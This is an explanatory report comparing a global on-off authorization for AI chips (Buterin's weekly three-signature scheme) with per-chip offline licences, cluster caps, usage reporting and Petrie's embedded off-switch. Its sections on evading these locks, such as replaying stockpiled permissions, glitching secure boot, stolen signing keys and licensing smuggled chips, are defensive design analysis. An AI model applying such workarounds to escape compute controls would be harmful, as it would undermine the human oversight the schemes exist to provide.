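# Global on-off authorization versus granular hardware limits on AI chips

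## How AI chips work together and how a chip can be made to need permission

AI chips are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Data centres use them in large numbers, and Nvidia designs most of those now in service. Several researchers have proposed chips that would work only while an outside body permits it, or that would limit or record their own use in narrower ways. Under the bluntest proposal, a global authorization, every industrial AI chip in the world would need the same recurring permission, and withholding it would stop them all. A regulator might instead license chips one at a time, cap how many can work together at high speed, collect records of how much computing they do, or ask for proof of what they computed.

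The choice between a single on-off switch and finer limits depends on how hard the hardware is to build, how much checking it takes to confirm that every chip complies, what harm people who hold or steal the controls could do, and which risks each design could address. These considerations conflict. A rule precise enough to catch one dangerous training run usually needs more complex hardware than a plain stop, and reveals more about the owner's work.

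Chips attract this attention because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, unlike data and code, which are easily copied, and that a few companies dominate the supply chain. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could cover these chips without affecting phones or laptops.

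### Training, inference and fast links

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which chips combine with an input by multiplying and adding. Training sets the parameters. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in the output, work out which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, and make those changes. They repeat this with new batches many thousands of times. In inference, the chips run the finished model to compute an answer, and the parameters stay fixed.

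The same chips can train AI models and run them for users, which is called inference. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and training, and inference for around a billion users. A lock that simply stops chips would therefore stop both kinds of work.

Frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, is far too large for one chip. The biggest of Meta's Llama 3 models has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s and that the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days.

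Developers usually split the work of training a model in two ways at once. They divide the model among different chips, so that one chip's output becomes another's input. They also make many copies of this arrangement and give each copy different examples. The copies must combine their corrections after every batch, or they would become different models. Thousands of chips therefore exchange large amounts of data at every step, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work.

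The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect, and they get slower with distance. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3,000 gigabytes per second between the chip and its own memory, 900 over NVLink (Nvidia's fast link between nearby chips) and 128 over the connection towards the wider network. Slow links make training more expensive but don't necessarily prevent it. US export controls kept the Chinese company DeepSeek from buying H100s, so it used the H800, which has about half the NVLink bandwidth. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, using a design that runs only part of the model for each piece of text and careful scheduling of computation and communication.

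A cluster can also span more than one building. According to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026), clusters of more than 100,000 chips need more power and cooling than a single data centre can provide, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing networks that join sites in different regions.

Inference depends less on the interconnect than training does. One copy of a model may need several chips, so the links among those chips still matter, and a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* compares inference hardware by memory and inter-chip communication as well as raw speed. But a copy answering one user doesn't need to exchange data with copies answering others. A limit on how many chips can work together therefore mainly affects training.

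### Counting computation

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Suppose also that the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice (their utilisation) and lose the rest to waiting and faults. Then:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

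10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A single chip would need nearly 800 years for the same work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. Frontier developers passed that threshold some time ago. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts the 405-billion-parameter Llama at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation, with lower-precision arithmetic that doubles each chip's speed, and arrives at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That cluster would cross the European threshold in about 17 hours. According to Ansari, the compute used for frontier training doubles roughly every six months, so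 any limit written as a fixed number of FLOP soon becomes outdated.

### How a chip checks for permission

A chip lock is a circuit or piece of firmware (low-level code stored in a device) that checks for permission and blocks the chip without it. The lock has to reject forged permissions, which it can do using public-key signatures. The body that grants permission uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce a new one. The chip needs only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart won't find the private key needed to forge permissions. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes wiring the public key into the circuit at manufacture so that nobody can swap it later. A lock can also require signatures from several bodies, called signatories, before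 a permission counts.

A chip's owner could save a genuine permission and feed it to the chip again later. To prevent this, the chip generates a nonce, a random number used once, and sends it to the authorizing body. The body signs a permission that includes the nonce, and the chip accepts only a signature that covers the nonce it has just made. Petrie calculates that with 128-bit nonces, the chance of a new nonce matching one from an earlier permission is about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion permissions.

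Including a chip's nonce in a permission ties that permission to one chip. A permission that is identical for all chips cannot include a separate nonce from each, so the chips need another way to check that it is new. They could require a serial number higher than the last one they accepted. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) uses this method for licences. It works only if each chip has memory that its owner cannot rewrite.

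An owner might try to bypass the lock by replacing the firmware that checks authorization signatures. The standard defence is secure boot, in which the device verifies the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at power-on before running it. Firmware from before the lock existed would still carry a valid signature, so manufacturers add rollback protection, which rejects any version below a stored minimum that can only rise. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both features, which is why Petrie's 2024 design needs no new hardware.

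Secure boot in turn depends on the hardware root of trust, a small protected circuit that holds the first code to run and the keys for verifying everything that runs after it. No other component checks this circuit. It can also hold a private key unique to the device. The chip uses that key to sign statements about itself, such as which firmware version it is running, and an outsider with the matching public key can check them remotely.

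These components are already in common use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, notes that iPhones use such hardware to block unauthorized apps and that Google uses it to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The paper also warns that commercial versions are generally not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device. Petrie and Aarne describe one way such an attacker could disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the secure-boot check so that a bad signature passes.

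Chips can have two levels of protection against physical attack. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has opened it, as the seals on monitored nuclear material do. Tamper-responsive hardware disables itself when opened. For instance, a fine conductive mesh might surround the chip, with sensors that detect a break in it and trigger a capacitor to send a destructive voltage through the circuits. Petrie and Aarne argue that the choice depends on whether the owner would break the rules secretly or openly. Tamper evidence, combined with inspections, deters secret violations. It does little against a state that has openly left an agreement, because the chips would already be running unlocked by the time an inspector could report the broken seals. Ansari argues that tamper-evident assurance, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, is the right standard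 for governance hardware in general. That seems right for records of past use, but it looks too weak for a lock that has to hold against an owner who openly defies the rules.

### Four questions that place a design

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. This is useful, but it puts global authorization and per-chip licences in the same category, because both enforce by stopping chips. The designs are easier to distinguish by asking whom each one affects, what it does to them, on what condition, and what happens when no message arrives.

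| Design | Whom it affects | What it does | Condition | When no message arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global authorization | All covered chips together | Stops them | All required signatories renew one shared permission (weekly, in Buterin's version) | Every covered chip stops when the current permission expires |
| Per-chip licence | One chip | Stops or slows it | The chip has a valid licence with time or computation left | That chip stops or slows when its allowance runs out |
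| Cluster cap | A group of linked chips | Limits how many exchange data at high speed | The group would exceed the permitted size | The existing cap stays in force |
| Usage reporting | Any covered chip, often counted by owner or site | Records how much it computes | None, or use above a reporting threshold | Chips keep running, and the gap may prompt an inspection |
| Workload attestation | The chips that did a particular job | Gives evidence of what they computed | A developer makes a claim that an outsider wants to check | Chips keep running, and the claim stays unproven |

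The global row follows *d/acc* (2025) by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who suggests weekly signatures from three international bodies, valid for every device. "All" here means all chips the scheme covers, and Buterin leaves out consumer hardware. The scheme still reaches well beyond the companies that build frontier models, because others hold a large share of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows.

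Designs can also be combined. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew licences only after seeing evidence that the chips had followed the rules. Their own proposal, flexHEG, is a processor in a protected casing that monitors an AI chip and enforces updatable rules. It could fit several rows of the table, depending on the rules installed. A cluster cap might also require outside approval for each new group of chips, so the group could not form if no approval came.

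With reporting and attestation, the chip or its owner sends the messages, and a missing message doesn't by itself stop the chip. With a lock, the chip stops if it doesn't receive permission to continue. Petrie's 2025 paper calls this a "deadman's switch" and justifies it on the grounds that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The drawback is that a broken network connection also stops the chips. Petrie's remedy is to let permissions last for days, which leaves time to restore the link or carry the messages by hand. But longer permissions also make a deliberate halt slower. If the signatories decided to halt everything just after issuing a weekly permission, the cluster of 200,000 H100s in the LessWrong estimate could perform almost another 10²⁶ FLOP before the permission expired, nearly ten times the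 European threshold.

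## The global on-off authorization

Vitalik Buterin proposed the global authorization in January 2025, partly in reply to people who work on AI safety. A year earlier he had argued that the world should speed up defensive technologies such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. His critics answered that the plan was fine if there were 50 years to carry it out. But they said artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) might be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that, so someone would also have to slow dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling objection he had received, and in *d/acc* he set out what regulation he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

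Buterin's first choice was legal liability. Courts would make the users of an AI system pay for harm it caused, along with the companies that developed it or offered it as a service. He would also consider extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. He prefers liability because it is general, while more specific rules can become outdated. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek's V3 then reached the quality of the leading models for about $6 million. However, liability does little about militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. He would choose the hardware lock only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

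### The terms of the proposal

Each unit of industrial-scale AI hardware, but no consumer device, would contain a trusted chip. The unit would keep running only if the chip received signatures each week from all three of the major international bodies in charge, at least one of which must have no military affiliation. The signatures would be the same for every device. The goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical period, giving people time to prepare. Buterin calls both liability and this authorization scheme stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

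He argues that identical signatures make the scheme all-or-nothing, since a signature that works for one device works for all the others. This is true if the signature is published, but the three bodies could instead send it privately to one favoured data centre, which would keep running while everyone else's chips stopped. The risk is that a leaked signature would restart chips all over the world.

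Buterin mentions an addition that would close this gap. The chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence behind it. Chips would then accept only signatures that the public could also obtain. Buterin would add this requirement only "if desired", but the all-or-nothing property seems to depend on it.

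### A normal week and a paused week

*d/acc* doesn't specify what the signed message contains. In one plausible version, each message carries a week number. Suppose a chip is running on the permission for week 100. During that week, the three signatories sign and publish a message containing the number 101. The data centre downloads the message once and passes a copy to every chip. The lock in each chip checks the three signatures against public keys stored at manufacture and checks that 101 is higher than the last number it accepted. If both checks pass, it writes 101 into memory that the owner cannot alter and adds seven days to the chip's running time, without interrupting the chip's AI work.

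Together, the signatories would need to produce only 156 signatures a year for the whole world, three for each week. If ten million chips each needed a separate permission every week, each signatory would have to produce 520 million a year. The global file would be perhaps a few hundred bytes, so a data centre with no internet connection could receive it by radio or on a memory stick.

A pause takes effect when at least one signatory withholds its signature for the week. The countdown in each chip runs out, the lock blocks the chip, and any training run or user request on it stops. Operators would probably have noticed days earlier that no new permission had appeared, and could have saved their work. The stored models stay intact. Chips that received the last permission at different times would stop at different times, unless the message set a common expiry date. A two-year pause would require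 104 consecutive weeks without a complete set of signatures. If the signatories published even one complete set in that time, every covered chip could run for another week.

### Where the remaining 1–10% would come from

Because the switch stops either all covered chips or none, any computing that continues during a shutdown must be on hardware outside the scheme. Buterin's 90–99% is therefore in effect a target for coverage. Some of the remaining computing would be on gaming cards and other consumer devices, which he deliberately leaves out. Some might be in small countries, since he doesn't want to force draconian measures on them. The rest would be on industrial chips made before the lock existed and chips that owners had hidden or altered.

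At first, older chips would probably be the largest group. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, every new industrial chip has a lock, and nobody retires or modifies the old ones. After one year, half of the computing power is still unlocked. The unlocked share falls to 10% after 3.3 years and to 1% after 6.6 years. If the stock triples every year instead, the share reaches those levels after 2.1 and 4.2 years. Buterin was writing for a world in which the danger might be five years away, so locking 99% of computing power in time would require very fast growth or some way to deal with chips already in use.

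Firmware might help with old chips, since Petrie's 2024 licensing design runs on H100s as Nvidia already makes them. Governments could also try to find the old chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, reports an analysis by his team that more than 99.9% of existing chips could be located and governed (Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*). After finding the chips, governments would still have to get the owners to modify them or switch them off under supervision.

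Even 1% of the world's computing power could matter. If the total were equal to 20 million H100s, 1% would equal 200,000, the size of the cluster in the LessWrong estimate of a frontier training run. Gaming cards spread over millions of homes would be of little use for such a run because the links between them are too slow. Unlocked data-centre chips that one government had gathered in one building would be much more useful.

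### Old signatures and the freshness problem

*d/acc* does not specify how a chip would reject an old signature. This report's analysis of that gap is original.

The version above relies on a week counter because one signature for all chips cannot be tied to each chip's nonce (its one-time random number). The counter establishes only the order of the permissions, not today's date.

Suppose an owner buys 10,000 chips and stores them unpowered for a year, saving the 52 permissions that the signatories publish in that time. When a pause begins, the owner switches the chips on and gives them the oldest saved permission. Its signatures are valid and its number is higher than that of the last one the chips accepted, so the locks allow seven days of work. The owner then supplies the next permission each week, and the chips run for a full year of the pause. At H100 speed and 40% utilisation, they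 would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twelve times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Proof of publication on a blockchain wouldn't prevent this, because the old signatures were public. A signed announcement of the pause wouldn't either, because the owner controls which messages reach the chips and could leave it out.

To use this trick, the owner must leave a chip idle for one week before the pause for each week it runs during the pause. A chip that ran continuously before the pause has no unused permissions. New chips are a worse problem, because if the counter starts at zero, a chip made in week 300 could use every permission published so far, nearly six years' worth. Manufacturers would have to set each counter to the current week, and even then the chip would start to accumulate unused weeks as soon as it went into storage.

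One remedy is to give each lock a trusted clock and each permission an expiry date, which the lock would check against the clock. A saved permission would then stop working after its week, even on a chip that had never been switched on. Every chip would still accept the same message, so the scheme would remain neutral between owners.

A crystal that drifts by 20 parts per million is accurate enough, since it gains or loses only about ten minutes a year. It is harder to keep the clock running while the chip is unpowered, perhaps for years. Every unit needs a battery inside its protected part, and the owner must not be able to stop, slow or reset the clock. When the battery dies, the chip must stay locked until the clock receives the correct time from a trusted source. The safest way to supply the time is in a signed message that includes a nonce generated by the chip. Whoever sends those messages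 could refuse to send them to particular chips, which brings back a little of the chip-by-chip control that Buterin wanted to avoid.

Alternatively, the signatories could sign one digest of all the chips' nonces. Each week every chip would generate a nonce, and a collector would combine the nonces using a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to obtain from different data. The collector would hash the nonces in pairs, then hash the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one digest remained. Each chip would receive that digest, signed by the three signatories, and the intermediate fingerprints it needs to recompute the digest from its own nonce. With ten million chips, each would need 24 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or less than a kilobyte. An unpowered chip generates no nonces, so its owner cannot stockpile permissions. An owner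 could save one permission for later, but no more than one, provided the lock keeps only one nonce open at a time.

The digest needs no clock or battery, but every covered chip in the world must send a message before a deadline each week. The original scheme needed no messages from chips. The digest is also less neutral. A collector who left out one company's nonces would stop that company's chips. During a pause, the signatories could sign a digest built only from a friendly army's nonces, a form of selective permission that identical signatures should prevent. The collector could publish the full list each week, about 160 megabytes for ten million 128-bit nonces. Outsiders could then detect omissions, though perhaps too late to help the company left out.

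The clock seems to suit Buterin's purpose better, because someone who defeats it gains the use of only one chip and has to repeat the work for the next. With the digest, whoever controls the list has power over every owner each week.

### The argument as premises

Buterin gives his reasons as a loose list. Put as an argument, they come to this:

1. Near-superintelligent AI may start to do things that risk catastrophic damage, and a slower transition would then be very valuable.
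2. Until then, the mere ability to stop the chips does developers little harm.
3. Locks on industrial hardware are enough to remove 90–99% of computing power, so nobody has to put kill switches in laptops or coerce small countries.
4. The quality of AI will go on depending heavily on computing power, so a rule about hardware will survive changes in technology.
5. Going online every week for a signature is annoying enough to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware.
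6. Random inspections can verify that the locks are in place.
7. A hardware lock with identical signatures is difficult to combine with exemptions for particular users.

Conclusion: if liability is not enough, industrial AI hardware should have the lock.

The premise that an unused lock does little harm depends on three organisations meeting every deadline. If a strike or a broken signing machine gives each a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is about 14%. Such a stop would interrupt both AI services and training everywhere. The signatories could avoid most of these accidents by signing several weeks ahead, but a deliberate pause would then take longer to start.

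Buterin's argument about changes in technology is stronger. SB-1047 contained a dollar figure that soon looked out of date, and the lock contains no such number. The lock also stops inference, which matters because newer models use more of their computing power when they answer questions. But somebody still has to define "industrial-scale", and that definition will become outdated as consumer devices improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a highly capable system. A leftover 5% of hardware outside the scheme would therefore be more useful at the end of a two-year pause than at the start.

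The premise about annoyance is the weakest. Most phones and laptops are online many times a day and could fetch a few hundred bytes without the owner noticing. Subscription software already checks its licence in much the same way. During a long pause, unlocked gaming cards would be an obvious loophole, so the pressure to extend the lock to consumer hardware would be greatest while the scheme was in use.

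Identical signatures make it hard to exempt a chip that has a lock, but they don't prevent a government from ordering chips without locks for its army.

### Replies, and what Buterin has said since

In an exchange reported by the crypto news site Coinlive, one critic called the proposal naive because it would need military enforcement, which "clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but said this was true of almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI. He thought his proposal was less difficult than other kinds of pause because the hardware enforces it. Governments would make the critical decisions before the dangerous period began. A country that wanted to defect during a pause would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation, whereas under an ordinary agreement it could secretly flip a few switches.

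This is a good answer to the worry about a sudden loss of nerve, but it is less convincing for a country that plans ahead. Such a country could fit months of preparation into a two-year pause, or begin before the pause started. It might not need new hardware if it had kept old unlocked chips or, with the counter design, a warehouse of unused ones. Krueger argues that making AI chips in secret would be extremely difficult because the process is so complex. If he is right, hidden stocks are a greater danger than hidden factories.

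Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that he recommended building a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90–99% if the risks became more acute, and treating huge data centres differently from smaller, decentralized systems. The headline presents him as an opponent of slowing AI now. That probably overstates his view, since BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use*, which covers the same exchange, reports that he personally supports a slower path. It also says he warned that companies could get around limits by splitting up data centres, moving them to lenient countries or assembling hidden supercomputers from consumer hardware. A lock inside each chip would still work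 if a data centre were split up or moved, but it wouldn't cover consumer hardware.

In 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic, who is better known online as Beff Jezos. Verdon speaks for e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin's d/acc stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The recording, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, includes a segment on whether to slow AI down. The venture capital firm a16z rereleased the recording in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Coinlive reported that Buterin considered it safer for AGI to arrive in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable, and he questioned whether humanity could choose the eight-year path. His hardware pause would provide at most two of those four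 extra years.

In his latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticizes a different kind of pause, the "plan C" that the blogger Scott Alexander had defended. Under this plan, safety-minded AI companies race ahead of the others, coordinate a pause among themselves when AI is about to become dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. Buterin objects that this amounts in practice to the same race that more openly nationalistic people want, though he claims only medium confidence in his views. He had similarly criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner in *d/acc* for wanting the United States to win a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin argued there that any limits should apply to everyone equally.

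The new essay also proposes dividing control. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes a "transparent sandbox" in which different countries would each physically hold part of a model's parameters, so that no single organisation could easily control the whole set. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that Buterin favours cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. The three signatures reflect a similar distrust of any single controller, but they apply to all industrial chips, whatever they are running, while the sandbox would divide control of one model.

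### Two proposals with similar names

The "Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues is narrower than Buterin's proposal, although he also uses the phrase "pause button". It would temporarily halt only the training of models above a computational threshold. Smaller training runs could continue, and so in principle could inference. The technical tools include caps on FLOP, licences that work offline, fixed sets of chips, and locks on which models a chip may run. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine these with registries that track chips from factory to user, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas. They compare this arrangement to a tax system, in which the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors look for evasion afterwards.

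A threshold has to be measured and kept up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two figures that often appear in regulatory proposals, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the capacity of a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s would reach the first, but a much smaller one could exceed the second given more time. They suggest that an expert panel should revise the threshold regularly, lowering it as models need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. A global authorization avoids this work, but it also stops hospitals, universities and companies that have nothing to do with frontier training. The two schemes also differ in readiness. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to deploy, but export controls and registries don't have to wait for new chips.

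The "Off Switch" is a broader idea. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, define it in their 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. This infrastructure would make possible a "Halt", their term for a coordinated stop to frontier AI work. Buterin's lock could form part of it, but so could a treaty backed by inspectors and a register of data centres, so the Off Switch doesn't have to be built into chips or depend on one shared signature.

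### Adoption by December 2026

No authority appears to have adopted a global authorization by early December 2026. The nearest official proposals are American bills with other targets. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). This bill is closer to SB-1047 than to Buterin's lock, because it depends on training cost and on companies obeying an order. In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill that would halt new data centres but leave existing chips running (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

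The technology is also at an early stage. In August a small group of engineers was still working on tools that could make a slowdown possible, as Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported. In September experts were still considering what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide to use it, according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

In November Krueger was still urging the next Congress to take up a pause. Under his plan, unlike Buterin's, factories would stop making chips for training and instead make "inference-only" chips that can only run approved models. These chips would need no weekly signature, and a thief or smuggler couldn't use them to advance frontier AI. They would also keep existing AI services running, which a global authorization cannot do once the signatures stop.

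## Licences issued chip by chip

A per-chip licence lets one chip run for a set time or amount of computation. The body that issues licences (the authorizer) can refuse a single stolen chip, or every chip belonging to a company that has broken a rule. A global authorization cannot single out a smuggler in this way. The authorizer can also refuse everyone, in which case all covered chips stop as their licences run out, much as they would if a global authorization were withheld.

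Licences act more slowly than most kill switches. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes systems that rapidly shut down a process that seems to be causing harm, such as those that halt refineries and chemical plants in dangerous conditions. But if an AI model starts attacking other computers when the chip it runs on has six days left on its licence, the chip can keep running the model for those six days. Licences are therefore better suited to dealing with theft, smuggling and deliberate changes of policy than to emergencies that unfold in hours.

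### Offline licensing

In January 2024 two US think tanks, RAND and CNAS, proposed this idea under the name "offline licensing". The chip checks its own licences, so it needs no internet connection, and its owner can deliver licences to it on a memory stick. RAND's working paper, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, divides the mechanism into a licence that states an allowance, a meter that counts what the chip does, and a throttle that limits the chip once the allowance is gone. O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same division. The meter could count running time, electricity, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, and chips already track many of these. According to Ansari, in RAND's version a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance.

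Companies already sell similar licences. Intel On Demand customers buy licences that unlock extra functions in Intel processors. According to Nvidia's licence server documentation, a machine with no network connection can take its licence for Nvidia's virtual-GPU software from a local file. These products show that offline licences are practical for ordinary customers. They are weaker evidence that such licences would stop determined opponents, because a customer who cheats gains only a product feature and risks a lawsuit.

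*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal form of offline licensing that might run on chips already in use, relying on their existing secure boot and rollback protection. In its example, the regulator signs a licence containing an allowance of 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the identity number of one chip, and a licence number. At about 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for an H100, the allowance lasts about a week.

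When the chip starts up, it looks for a stored licence with the chip's identity number, a valid signature, a plausible allowance of cycles and a licence number higher than any it has used before. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and because the aim was only to enable or disable chips, without assessing what they compute. Later proposals have used other units. *Resourced Authority* (2026) applies offline licensing to AI agents already in use. A slow online process sets a budget for the agent, and the chip deducts each use locally. The budget must be in a unit that hardware can measure, such as FLOP, running time, or the number of tool calls.

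Keeping a permanent record of used licences is harder. The safest place is a set of eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. Suppose 100 are free and each licence burns one. A chip that should last five years then needs licences of at least 18 days each, so a general halt could take 18 days to reach every chip. A chip also loses the rest of its current licence whenever it loses power, so owners need spare licences, which they could also use to keep working through a halt. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

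The firmware is a single point of weakness. If the manufacturer ever signs a version with a serious flaw, a chip can keep running it until someone raises that chip's minimum version. Petrie also accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware lock, though they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

A firmware lock for the H100 also needs Nvidia's signature, and the company opposes the idea. In August 2025 its security chief argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control, like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The post also cites the Clipper chip of 1993, a US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

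Part of this argument does not apply to offline licensing, because the mechanism would be public and a licence is a file that the owner loads, which gives the regulator no way into the chip. Nvidia's complaint about single points of failure is harder to dismiss. Petrie admits in a later paper that a thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and that if someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stay off permanently. He recommends backups in several places, several independent signers, and different keys for different batches of chips.

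### The embedded off-switch

In September 2025 Petrie proposed moving the lock out of the firmware and into the chip's circuits, in thousands of copies. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but essential job, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. The blocks work independently:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its job.
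2. Each block generates a nonce. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. Each block checks the signature on its licence and checks that the licence contains the nonce it has just made.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
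6. The block subtracts one for each operation it permits. At zero, it stops its piece of the chip's logic.

The controller and the network don't have to be trustworthy, because a block rejects altered licences and stays locked until it receives a valid one. The blocks also don't need a permanent record of old licences, because an old licence contains the wrong nonce. This removes the eFuse problem. However, a chip that restarts needs a fresh set of licences before it can do anything, so the authorizer has to answer quickly at any hour.

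In the main version of the design, the authorizer can't tell which chip a licence is for, a gap that Petrie doesn't discuss. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it, and the blocks store no secret for signing requests, so the authorizer knows only who sent the nonce. An approved company could therefore obtain licences for a smuggled chip by presenting its nonces as coming from the company's own registered chips. If the authorizer limits each company to the number of licences its registered chips need, the company would have to leave one registered chip idle for each smuggled one. The design would then cap each owner's total computing power without controlling which chips supply it. One of Petrie's variants would close the gap by combining a permanent block number with a counter in each nonce, so that a licence works only on the block with that number.

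### Why an attacker must defeat most of the blocks

Someone defending a computer system usually has to stop every attack, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that thousands of blocks reverse this, because disabling one block frees only a small piece of logic and the rest of the chip still doesn't work. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must get around every block, and in another that the attacker must get around the majority. The number needed depends on how much of the locked logic a computation can avoid, so Petrie wants auditors to check that several blocks control each path through the chip.

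The attacker also has to leave the chip working. Petrie would place each block's security circuits right beside the logic they control, so that a clumsy alteration ruins both. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks, the attacker must disable 5,000, and each attempt has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact. The chip then has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of surviving all 5,000 attempts, compared with 99.9% if it had a single lock. The attacker must start again on every chip, which matters because Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Petrie mainly has in mind a secret project with a billion dollars. Defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips is the more ambitious goal.

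This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. But a design flaw would be present in all 10,000 copies, and one stolen key could satisfy them all. Petrie therefore recommends building several kinds of block into each chip, with different signature methods, some resistant to quantum computers.

One kind would use no cryptography. The block and the authorizer would share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence would have to reproduce 50 that the block selects at random. Petrie estimates that five years of licences would reveal at most half the bits. With a one-second delay on each attempt, guessing a valid licence would still take about a year.

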